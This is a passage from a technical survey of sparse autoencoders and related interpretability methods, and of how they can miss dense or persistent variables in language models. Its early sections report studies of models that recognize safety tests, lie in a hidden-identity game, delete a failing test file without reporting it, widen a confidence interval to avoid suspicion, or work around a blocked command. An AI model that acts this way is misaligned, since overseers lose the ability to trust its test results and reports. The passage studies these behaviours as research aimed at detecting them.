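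### Awareness of being tested

If a model recognizes safety tests, its good behavior in them may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a search for this awareness. Researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer partway through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model.

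Latents for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among the ten whose average activation had increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. In one dataset, Anthropic measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's comments about being tested could not have caused the increase. Activations barely changed on pretraining documents.

These latents have labels such as "fake or suspicious content", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety", and none of them simply means "this is a test". A further search found related latents, including one for tests from fate or God and another for living in a simulation or dream. The dictionary apparently represents awareness of testing through several neighboring concepts, each of which also applies to text unrelated to tests.

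To see whether these directions affect behavior, the researchers subtracted them at every token while the model responded to 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Without this intervention, the final model wrote in over 80% of cases that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made such remarks less common, and suppressing some raised the misbehavior rate to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents by the same amount led to no misbehavior. The effect was smaller in a test of research sabotage and absent in one involving financial crimes.

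Even without steering, the latents' average activation per token predicted the behavior of an earlier snapshot slightly better than chance. Anthropic reports that the latents fire strongly on many tokens in the scenarios, which suggests a dense state within a test, but this is not a measured firing rate.

The later work on Claude Mythos Preview measured how common this awareness is. Much of this work used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe a single activation in words. The researchers applied it to the colon after "Assistant", where Mythos Preview often stores information about its coming reply. They found signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns in simulated audits, and Mythos Preview usually did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of awareness.

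Awareness of testing is therefore far from constant across an ordinary mixture of conversations, so an SAE could in principle learn it. Supervised methods were not clearly better here. Anthropic built a probe from pairs of prompts, one describing a situation as a test and the other not, but the probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results.

One coding transcript comes closer to measuring density within a conversation. The model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not report the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. The SAE had active latents for knowingly breaking rules, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They suspect this is a limitation of the SAE, which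 may have been too small to learn such a latent.

This is the clearest case in the system card of a persistent state without an identified latent, but it doesn't show why no latent was identified. The verbalizer can produce false details, and the prompt had already described what the model's reward depended on. Anthropic also did not test whether the supposed awareness affected the deletion. Even if the awareness was real, several latents could have represented it together without any of them having a recognizable label.

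The system card also describes large-scale monitoring with SAE latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. The monitoring software flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. This found several real problems, including a search for files containing grading criteria. However, like Ma and colleagues' method for selecting reasoning latents, it could miss a state that stays moderately active throughout.

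Anthropic continues to use SAE latents. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes them, attribution graphs, and an earlier version of the verbalizer as practical tools for investigating behavior. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model shows significant rates of awareness that it is being evaluated or graded, which it does not always mention.

### Latents labeled "deception"

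*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a latent called "deception" can reveal an intention to deceive, using a game of hidden identities. The model learns that it secretly leads one team. When the other players ask which side it is on, lying gives it a chance to win. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

For Gemma 2, the team examined Gemma Scope latents whose automatic labels mention deception. Latents labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The team then tried turning more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B fully up or down, but the model continued to lie. Turning down latents for topics such as bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, though.

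These results are a good reason not to use such labels as a lie detector. They are weaker evidence that the dictionaries lack latents for deception, because the labels are based on text that activates the latents. A latent that fires on news stories about fraud can be labeled "deception" even if it is unrelated to the model's own lies. The failure may also have little to do with density. The lie in the game can be a single short sentence, and DeLeeuw and colleagues did not measure how long any intention to deceive lasted.

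The team got a more positive result with insider trading. They gave 149 prompts to a version of Llama 70B and found that unlabeled latents separated responses that carried out a trade from refusals. But in a labeled dictionary for a smaller Llama model, the latents that separated them best concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and quantities in structured data. Such latents may distinguish text about trading from text that refuses to trade, without detecting dishonesty.

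Anthropic had more success with Claude Mythos Preview, using latents chosen from contrasting examples of each concept. In one episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, then widened its stated confidence interval to look less suspicious. Latents for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion fired at the same time. In another, latents for evasion and secrecy fired while the model wrote a workaround for a blocked command, although the text didn't mention evasion or secrecy. These are individual cases, and the researchers found many of them because the latents fired, so they don't show how often the latents miss deception.

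A model may also have no single internal variable for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest possible case, a feature that must activate whenever a model lies, and explains why such a feature need not exist. Its extreme example is a system that answers from a store of saved responses. An observer might reasonably classify some of these responses as strategic deception, but the system would look up false responses in the same way as true ones, so no classifier could learn to spot new lies from its internals. A real model is not a lookup table, but some of its falsehoods could come from habits that involve no common intention to deceive.

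### A shift that finetuning leaves everywhere

Finetuning can create a state close to the limiting case, in which the variable has nearly the same value on all text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 finetuned models, based on seven language models, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Each had been finetuned to state false facts, give bad advice, play a word-guessing game or express a preference for cats. The team ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions.

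These averages contained information about the finetuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. The researchers inserted the difference vector into a prompt designed to make the model name what the vector represents. For the model finetuned to express a love of cats, the most likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant, depending on the kind of finetuning and the model. Adding the vector while a model generated text also made the output resemble the finetuning data.

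The team turned this into a blind audit, in which an agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what a model had learned without access to its training data. Given the results from the difference vectors and five prompts to test its ideas, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent without those results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The audit did not use an SAE, so it shows that the information was present but not whether a sparse dictionary would have recovered it.

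These results partly measure density. The team checked positions up to 128 and found the trace throughout, though it was generally weaker at later positions. An average over 10,000 texts doesn't show that every token has the same shift. That the shift is constant is inferred from the trace appearing on unrelated text at so many positions.

The team's explanation is that every finetuning example shares a subject, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the finetuned model's activation along the difference vector with that of the original model. Predictions got worse on the finetuning data. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models tested, as expected if the shift were a form of overfitting. In a Gemma model, predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but similar replacements along unrelated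 directions also made them worse.

An SAE trained only on the finetuned model's activations could store such a shift in its bias, so an SAE trained on the original model is more likely to reveal it. If δ is the shift and eᵢ is latent i's encoder direction, the input to that latent changes by eᵢ · δ on every token. Latents that point in a similar direction to δ will therefore fire more often or more strongly. The comparison of average activations in GPT-4o could pick up a constant shift in this way if the dictionary already had latents close to the shift's direction.

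Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data weakened the trace. One ordinary example for every ten finetuning examples weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agents no longer identified the subjects reliably. A model trained on such a mixture no longer benefits from always representing the subject, so it may learn to represent it only where it is relevant. The disposition would then be sparser, and a latent could reveal it better than an average over unrelated text. Broad chat training also left little or no trace of this kind, so the results for narrow finetuning probably overstate how easily averages reveal a disposition in a commercial chatbot.

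### When comparing two models goes wrong

Crosscoders extend the comparison to individual latents. The version for comparing models uses one sparse code z for both, but gives each latent a separate direction in each model:

x̂_base = D_base z + b_base

x̂_chat = D_chat z + b_chat

If a latent's direction in the base model has length zero, the latent seems to represent something that chat training introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that an L1 penalty can create this appearance in two ways.

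Shrinkage can make a latent look exclusive to the chat model even when the base model also represents the concept. For each active latent, the penalty is λ times its strength times the combined length of its chat and base directions. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and λ is 0.5. The code with the lowest loss represents the concept with a strength of 0.75 in the chat model and zero in the base model, because including the base direction would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. The base model's share of the concept remains in the reconstruction error.

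The other is decoupling. If one latent represents a concept with strength 1 in both models, the penalty is 2λ. The penalty is the same if two latents, one for each model, always fire together to represent it. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the concept can appear as two separate findings, one about the chat model and one about the base model. BatchTopK should discourage this, because the pair would use two of the limited number of active latents instead of one. BatchTopK also doesn't penalize the length of the directions, which removes the cause of shrinkage.

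Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most turned out not to be when the team measured how strongly each latent's chat direction was present in the base model's activations. The same test showed that most of the seemingly exclusive latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were specific to the chat model, including some for refusals, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own emotions.

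Even the better crosscoder missed some of what distinguishes the chat model from the base model. The team added its latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Using all the latents removed 78% of the difference on the first few tokens of a reply but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error worked slightly better than swapping in its reconstruction. Whatever sustains the chat model's behavior through a long reply is therefore at least as much in the error as in the dictionary. It could be a persistent state, such as the assistant persona, or many small effects unrelated to density.

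Some of the chat model's distinctive behavior depends on very few tokens. About 40% of the BatchTopK latents specific to the chat model fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at only those markers matched its predictions at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Attention lets later tokens use information from the markers, so a state that governs a whole reply doesn't have to be in every token's activation. An ordinary sparse latent that fires once per turn could capture such a state.

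A shift that chat training added to every token would be harder to find with a crosscoder. The crosscoder has a separate bias term for each model, so the shift could appear entirely in b_chat − b_base, and researchers who searched only the latents would miss it. They could examine that difference directly with the same techniques that revealed the love of cats.

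## Dictionaries redesigned for dense or slowly changing variables

If an SAE loses a dense variable because of an assumption built into its design, a dictionary without that assumption should recover it. The new dictionary might reconstruct more of the activation, which would show that the SAE had discarded something. Or it might reconstruct no more than before but make the variable easier to find, as most redesigns so far have done.

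### Separating what earlier tokens predict

Standard SAEs assume that activations are independent across tokens, and *Priors in Time* measures how far activations depart from this assumption. In the two language models tested, the preceding 500 activations could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The number of dimensions the activations occupied also grew steadily with position in the text, whereas under a standard SAE's assumptions the 500th token should need about as many latents as the fifth.

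The paper's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, rebuilds each activation from two codes that share one dictionary D:

x̂ₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ)

The predictable code pₜ comes first. An attention step compares the current activation with all earlier ones, gives each earlier token a weight, and combines their codes using those weights. The method then subtracts Dpₜ from the activation and encodes the remainder with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step, which gives the novel code nₜ. Training minimizes

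‖xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ)

where R is a sparsity penalty. It applies only to the novel code, so a state that lasts for a whole conversation can appear in pₜ on every token without using up the sparsity budget. The current activation helps to choose the weights, so pₜ is not a true forecast, but its content comes from earlier tokens.

On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations. They tied at 75% on code, and Temporal Feature Analysis led by 73% to 72% on simple stories. If the SAE had been discarding a large, slowly changing component, the gap should have been much wider. The SAE could still have missed a variable that accounts for little variance, but Temporal Feature Analysis seems mainly to reorganize what SAEs already reconstruct.

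In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that Temporal Feature Analysis, despite an attention module that adds about a billion parameters, reconstructed activations less accurately than their own design at an equal budget.

The predictable code supplied 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel code explained about 65%. A vector that is identical on every token adds length but explains no variance, so part of the predictable code may be acting as a bias.

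### What the predictable code contains

To see which code follows slow changes, the researchers split each sequence of activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of equal energy. They then used a measure called CKA to compare each code with each part. CKA is 1 when the similarities between tokens follow the same pattern in both representations.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
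|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

An average over earlier tokens changes slowly no matter what is averaged, so some of this result follows from the design. A running average of ordinary SAE codes would be a useful baseline.

A similar doubt applies to a test on 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries. Predictable codes were much more alike for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, and SAE codes showed little of this difference. But tokens from the same event are also closer together and share more of their history, which could also explain the result. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would show whether being in the same event matters in itself.

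The strongest evidence comes from a graph that Gemma could not have seen in training. The researchers assigned common words such as "apple" and "car" to the graph's nodes and gave Gemma a 500-step random walk between neighboring words. As it read the walk, Gemma began to predict neighbors correctly. A plot of the predictable codes reproduced the graph's layout, while SAE codes did so only partly. The researchers also replaced the last token's representation with that of another node. With the predictable code, this changed Gemma's predictions as the graph required for four of nine nodes, while no other code allowed such edits.

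In 1,000 chat conversations, the predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and arranged them smoothly from early to late. Speaker role and position are both dense variables. However, the evidence is two-dimensional plots, which can hide information that a code contains, so linear probes on each code would be a fairer comparison.

The novel code is the readable part of the method. Its latents have recognizable subjects, such as optimism, slang and universities, and the usual labelling tools work on them. The researchers did not label individual entries of the predictable code, which holds the slow variables. The method therefore shows that a slow variable is present, as a probe or a plot of principal components might, but does not give it a named latent.

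Results also depend on the layer. In a late layer of a Llama model, the novel code came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. The researchers suggest that later layers drop context that no longer helps predict the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

### Latents that agree on neighboring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE's encoder alone and change its loss. They designate the first 20% of latents as high-level and train them to rebuild the activation as well as they can by themselves. The other latents fill in the rest. A further term compares the high-level codes of adjacent tokens. If zᵢ is the code of a token and zᵢ′ that of the token before it, the term for pair i is

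−log[exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′))]

where s is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all pairs in the training batch. This term is small when a token's code resembles its neighbor's more than it resembles codes from elsewhere in the batch.

Such a loss favors variables that last for a while but differ between texts. Suppose each text has a single topic latent of strength 1. Neighboring tokens then have a similarity of 1, and tokens from texts on different topics have a similarity of 0. Adding a second latent of the same strength that fires on every token of every text raises the similarity between different texts to 0.5. This halves the contrast, so the loss discourages high-level latents for universal states. The loss should favor position, because neighboring tokens have almost the same position and other pairs in the batch usually do not, but the team's probes did not cover position.

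In tests on exam questions, small groups of latents from temporal SAEs predicted the question's subject and which question a token came from considerably better than groups from standard SAEs. They predicted the token's part of speech about as well. In Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK, and automated interpretability scores were the same. Temporal SAEs therefore make topic, a dense variable, easier to find in latents that people can interpret.

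The table illustrates this tradeoff by comparing variations on the design with the standard temporal SAE. It gives the change in accuracy for probes on five latents in Pythia-160M.

| Change to the design | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half of the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Penalize changes between neighbors, without contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

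Improving access to the surrounding context reduced access to part of speech. About 20 active latents per token may be too few to represent both.

The design does not cleanly separate meaning from syntax, although Bhalla and colleagues describe the low-level latents as syntactic. The high-level latents held most of the information about subject and context, but both groups held equal amounts of information about part of speech. This makes sense because the high-level latents also have to reconstruct the activation, which part of speech helps them do.

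### What ordinary SAEs leave behind

Luo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that standard SAEs lose persistent information. They tried to reduce an SAE's error on one token by adding back the latents that had fired on an earlier token, each with a learned weight. On new text, this removed part of the error, but less as the tokens got further apart. Latents from shuffled, unrelated text did not help. The weights were mostly positive, so a latent's direction was often still present in the activation when the SAE gave it too little strength or none. Sparsity is a plausible cause, since a weakened variable can drop out of the limited set of active latents while the model still represents it.

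Their persistent SAE gives each latent a memory. If latent j has strength aⱼ on the current token, its stored value hⱼ becomes

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

and the decoder reads the stored values. Training sets each λⱼ between 0 and 0.999. With λⱼ = 0, the latent behaves like an ordinary one. With λⱼ = 0.99, its stored value takes about 69 tokens to halve after the latent stops firing.

Most latents in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B learned short memories, and a small minority learned long ones. A linear probe on the slowest latents predicted the current subject nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen with the subject labels. Unlike temporal SAEs, this method does not require deciding in advance which latents should be slow. Reconstruction was competitive with standard SAEs but not clearly better. The stored code has more non-zero entries than the 20 allowed for new activations,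 though reconstruction stayed within the range of standard SAEs with only 20 entries kept.

### Coding whole passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested temporal SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model than Bhalla's team had used for its main results. One task used the codes to match a passage with another from the same document that shared few words with it. With the temporal SAE, the correct passage ranked in the top five for 64.1% of queries, the best result for any SAE that encodes single tokens.

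A second task concerned backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. The temporal SAE detected reasoning well in the original texts, but when the researchers removed cue words such as "wait" and kept the change of plan, its backtracking latent detected fewer than 5% of passages. Smoother latents thus helped with subject matter, but this one still depended on a cue. Ma's team found the same dependence in "reasoning" latents in ordinary SAEs.

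Wang's team proposes SAEs that encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging favors persistent variables. In a 128-token passage, a variable present throughout keeps its full strength, while one that appears on a single token shrinks to 1/128. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average. Another, Cross-Chunk, uses it to predict the average of the neighboring passage, a task for which the exact wording is less useful.

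Cross-Chunk found the matching passage in 77.0% of cases, and Mean-Chunk recognized 66% of the backtracking passages that had no cue words. In a random sample of latents, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's responded to a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. The team was testing its own designs, but the results suggest that the gains came from encoding longer stretches of text rather than from a denser code. The passage-level SAEs averaged 128 active latents per passage, while the baselines averaged 128 per token, so the new codes were sparser for the same amount of text.

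However, the code no longer shows where in the passage something happened. It also loses almost all information about position, because the researchers restart the position count for each passage and then average over all of its tokens.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs target absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B in which the first 2,048 latents also had to work as a complete dictionary. So did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss adds up the squared errors at all five sizes:

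Σₘ ‖x − (D₁:ₘz₁:ₘ + b)‖²

where the subscript 1:m means that the reconstruction uses only the first m latents.

Suppose a specific feature occurs only with a general one, both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. Suppose also that the small dictionary has a latent only for the general feature. When both features are present and this latent fires, the small dictionary's squared error is 1, from the missing specific feature. If absorption stops this latent from firing, the error rises to 2. In a standard SAE, the specific latent would also reconstruct the general feature, but the small dictionary does not include that latent.

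For first letters in Gemma, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 with 40 active latents per token, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent per letter, versus three for BatchTopK. In a small model trained on children's stories, the Matryoshka SAE's general latent for female words kept firing on "Lily" and "Sue", which specific latents had absorbed in a standard SAE.

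Nested training lowered the explained variance from 72% to 70% and took about 50% longer. The latents were about as interpretable as BatchTopK's and did better on most tests of finding or removing a single concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar advantages on SAEBench but adds that nested training does not fully solve the problems of SAEs. One remaining problem is hedging, which Chanin's team found to be worse in nested dictionaries.

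These results show that nesting can preserve at least one dense concept, the first letter, but they do not cover position or topic. Bhalla's team used a two-level Matryoshka SAE as a baseline. They found that its general latents held most of its part-of-speech information, but that it did worse than the temporal SAE on subject and context. A latent can help reconstruct many tokens without tracking anything that persists from one token to the next.

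### The shape each encoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design assumes that concepts have a particular geometry. Each latent fires in some region of activation space, and it can represent a concept cleanly only if that region can match the concept's shape.

In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, which means it fires for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. The design therefore relies on such a boundary being able to separate each concept from the rest. If a model stored position along a straight line, one latent could fire for all positions after 100 or all positions before 50, but not only for those between 50 and 100. If the line were curved, a flat boundary could separate a middle stretch from both ends, which is how each latent for character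 count in Claude 3.5 Haiku could cover its own range.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the k largest to activate. Ignoring biases, doubling the length of an activation does not change the ranking of the latents, so TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by length alone. TopK also uses the same number of latents on every token, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

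Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster representing a concept. In two dimensions, some ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outlying cluster perfectly (F1 of 1), but none exceeded an F1 of 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs adjusted the number of active latents.

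The team then built an SAE called SpaDE, which assumes that distance separates concepts. Each latent has a reference point wᵢ in activation space, and the code is

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing that number so that the results add up to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 3 to three reference points, the code is 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so nearby points share the activation and distant ones get none. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters.

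Part of speech is the one dense variable in these experiments. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences from a simple artificial grammar formed a cluster of activations for each part of speech. SpaDE's best latents identified the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU did less well. The clusters also had different dimensions, so TopK needed a different k for each. In a vision model, SpaDE's latents corresponded to interpretable parts of images, such as hands, windows and fish fins.

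The advantage probably would not carry over to dense variables in a large language model. Hindupur and colleagues considered only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a word has a part of speech, a position and a topic all at once. Ordinary latents need 27 directions to represent 17 parts of speech and ten ranges of position, but a code based on distance might need a reference point for each of the 170 combinations. The researchers present SpaDE as an example of fitting a design to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

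### A linear path beside the latents

A skip transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input x as

ŷ = Dz + b + Wx

where Wx is the linear path around the sparse latents. Suppose the input contains a variable of strength v along direction u, and the MLP responds by adding 0.5v along direction w. Setting W to 0.5wuᵀ reproduces this for every value of v, on every token, without activating a latent. The path cannot reproduce a nonlinear response, such as one that begins only when v passes a threshold. Unlike the rank-24 channel that Deng's team added to an SAE, W has no limit on its rank.

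McDougall and colleagues found that the linear path improved reconstruction at a given sparsity in Gemma 3. In an example prompt for the 1B chat model, fewer latents were also needed to account for a given share of the influence on the model's prediction. They did not identify any particular variable that W carries, so the argument that the path handles dense variables is based on what it could do. W also has no separate parts to label, though a researcher who already knows a variable's direction can multiply it by W and inspect the result.

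The release includes transcoders with and without the linear path, but the penalty on frequent latents suppresses them in both versions. This makes it harder to tell which frequent latents disappear because the path is available. A clean test would need transcoders trained without the penalty.

### Frequent latents in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 combines several of these ideas, with dictionaries of up to a million latents for five sizes of Gemma 3. Its SAEs use both nested training, which encourages general latents, and the penalty on frequent latents. These conflict for common variables. The smallest nested dictionary could use one latent for a variable that is true on half of all tokens, but a strong frequency penalty favors splitting that variable across several latents. Nesting may therefore keep general concepts from being split if they are too infrequent to be penalized, but not the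 most common ones.

The main sparsity penalty has the form

λ(2/L)(‖z‖₀ − L)²

where L is the target number of active latents. As written, it applies to each token separately, so it discourages using many latents on some tokens and few on others. This could be a poor fit if activations later in a text do contain more information, as *Priors in Time* found in other models. The targets range from 10 to 150, all below the level of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B begin to deteriorate, although the right level for Gemma 3 may differ.

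Even with the densest latents removed, the more frequent of the remaining latents in Gemma 3 1B were slightly harder to explain than the rarer ones. McDougall and colleagues used nested training throughout their SAEs, but they list as an open problem whether it resolves feature splitting.

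## Methods that do not require sparse activations

Most of the redesigned dictionaries still use a sparse code for at least part of the activation. Several other methods don't use one, including simple averages, classifiers, decompositions of the model's weights, and language models trained to describe activations in words. Most of these methods have much less trouble with frequent concepts, but each requires something extra, such as labels, a comparison or a lot of computing power.

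### Averaging over positions and texts

The simplest way to isolate a dense variable is to average over everything else. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

x(c, t) = m + p(t) + q(c) + r(c, t)

Here m is the mean over all tokens in all texts. The position part p(t) is the mean over all texts at position t, minus m. The context part q(c) is the mean over all positions in text c, minus m. The remainder r is what is left after subtracting m, p(t) and q(c).

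As an illustration, take a single entry of the activation in two texts of three tokens each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Text B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. Position 3 averages 8, so its position part is 3. Text A averages 6, so its context part is 1. The third token of text A has a value of 10, which is 5 + 3 + 1 plus a remainder of 1.

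A variable that is the same everywhere ends up in m, as it would in an SAE's bias. A topic or persona that lasts for a whole text ends up in q. Part of speech changes from word to word, so most of it stays in r.

Song and Zhong applied this to several language models, typically using 6,400 texts. In nearly every layer, the position parts lay along a smooth curve, often a spiral, that spanned only about 9 to 13 dimensions. The curve kept its shape on unfamiliar kinds of text and even on random tokens, but its size varied a lot between models. On the same web text, the position parts along their strongest directions were 84% as large as the centered activations in GPT-2, but only 14% in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token at the input, while Llama 2 uses position only inside attention, which probably explains much of the difference.

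The massive activation on the first token may also account for part of the GPT-2 figure, because anything that happens at a fixed position counts as position here. But a single outlier would not produce a smooth curve in 11 dimensions.

The curve seems to matter for attention. In more than 43% of GPT-2's attention heads, the positional part of the attention score was highest for the current token at over 80% of positions. Since the curve is smooth, nearby tokens also score highly, which could explain why so many heads attend mainly to recent text.

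The context vectors formed clusters by document or topic. In GPT-2, two context vectors from the same cluster had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for vectors from different clusters. Position and context vectors were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 in Llama 2, so a method that reads one should have little interference from the other.

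This approach recovers position as one object, whereas the GPT-2 dictionary that Chughtai and Lau studied spread it over about 50 latents. It needs no human labels, because each token's position and text are already known. But it finds only variables that correspond to position or text. Distance from the last full stop varies across texts at a given position, so it mostly averages out of p and stays in the remainder. To recover it, a researcher would have to group tokens by that distance instead, as Anthropic's team did with character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

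The context part also combines the text's topic, language, style and speaker, and the calculation doesn't separate them. If a state starts halfway through a text, half of its strength goes into the text's average and the remainder holds the difference. Context averages are also noisier. Averaging 6,400 independent values reduces noise by a factor of 80, but averaging the 128 tokens of a short text reduces it by a factor of 11 at most, and by less if neighboring tokens are similar.

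### Differences of means and linear probes

The difference of class means is the average activation where a concept is present minus the average where it is absent. It requires labels for that concept and averages over everything else. Persona vectors and the assistant axis are both of this kind. One label per conversation is enough for a state that lasts the whole conversation. The concept's frequency doesn't matter as long as the researcher can find examples without it.

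A linear probe uses the same labels but finds the direction that best separates the two classes. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix Σ and means μ₁ and μ₀, the best direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The factor Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. This makes the probe a better detector than the difference of means, but it can also make it a worse direction for steering.

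Suppose the model writes a yes/no concept along (1, 0), and a dense variable such as position along (1, 1). If the concept has strength c and position has strength p, the activation is

c(1, 0) + p(1, 1) = (c + p, p)

If p is unrelated to c, the difference of means is (1, 0). Reading the activation along that direction gives c + p. A probe can instead use (1, −1), which gives c alone.

The concept's direction, (1, 0), is better for steering, even though the probe's direction, (1, −1), is better for detection. Adding (1, 0) raises the concept by 1 and leaves position unchanged. Adding (1, −1), which equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), raises the concept by 2 but lowers position by 1. The probe works as a detector because it cancels position, and to do that its direction has to include some of the position direction. Dense variables make this problem more common because they add variation on every token,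 and a good probe has to cancel that variation.

The difference of means also includes any other variable whose average differs between the two classes. If position averages 0.5 higher where the concept is present, the difference becomes (1.5, 0.5), and steering with it also shifts position. Matching the two classes for position would fix this, but researchers can match only variables they have thought of.

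Estimating a direction also takes a fair number of examples. Suppose the true difference has length 5 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each dimension. The estimated difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.46 with the true one when there are 50 examples of each class, and about 0.92 when there are 1,000. An estimate from a few dozen prompts might still detect the concept even if most of it lies in irrelevant directions.

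In the comparisons described earlier, probes recovered position and part of speech from intact activations at least as well as any dictionary did. But probes can only confirm variables that someone has already named, and neither probes nor dictionaries work on a state that never changes in the labelled data.

### Principal components

Principal components need no labels and work for dense concepts, but they describe shared variation rather than separate concepts. Suppose two independent variables of equal variance lie along unit vectors u and v, which are less than 90 degrees apart. The first component then points along u + v and the second along u − v, so each contains equal amounts of both variables. If u and v are perpendicular, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, and any pair of perpendicular axes in it can serve as the principal components.

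The components recover the plane that contains both variables. For a quantity stored along a curve, which has no natural axes, this plane is often the useful part.

Principal components work best after averaging has removed other sources of variation, as with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the role vectors behind the assistant axis. On raw activations, the first component often reflects massive activations instead, and later components mix whichever variables have high variance. A dense variable with little variance could be spread over hundreds of components.

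### Decomposing the weights

Another approach divides the model's weights into parts, rather than its activations. The main assumption is that the model uses only some of these parts on any given token. An activation can then be arbitrarily dense, as long as few parts are needed to process it.

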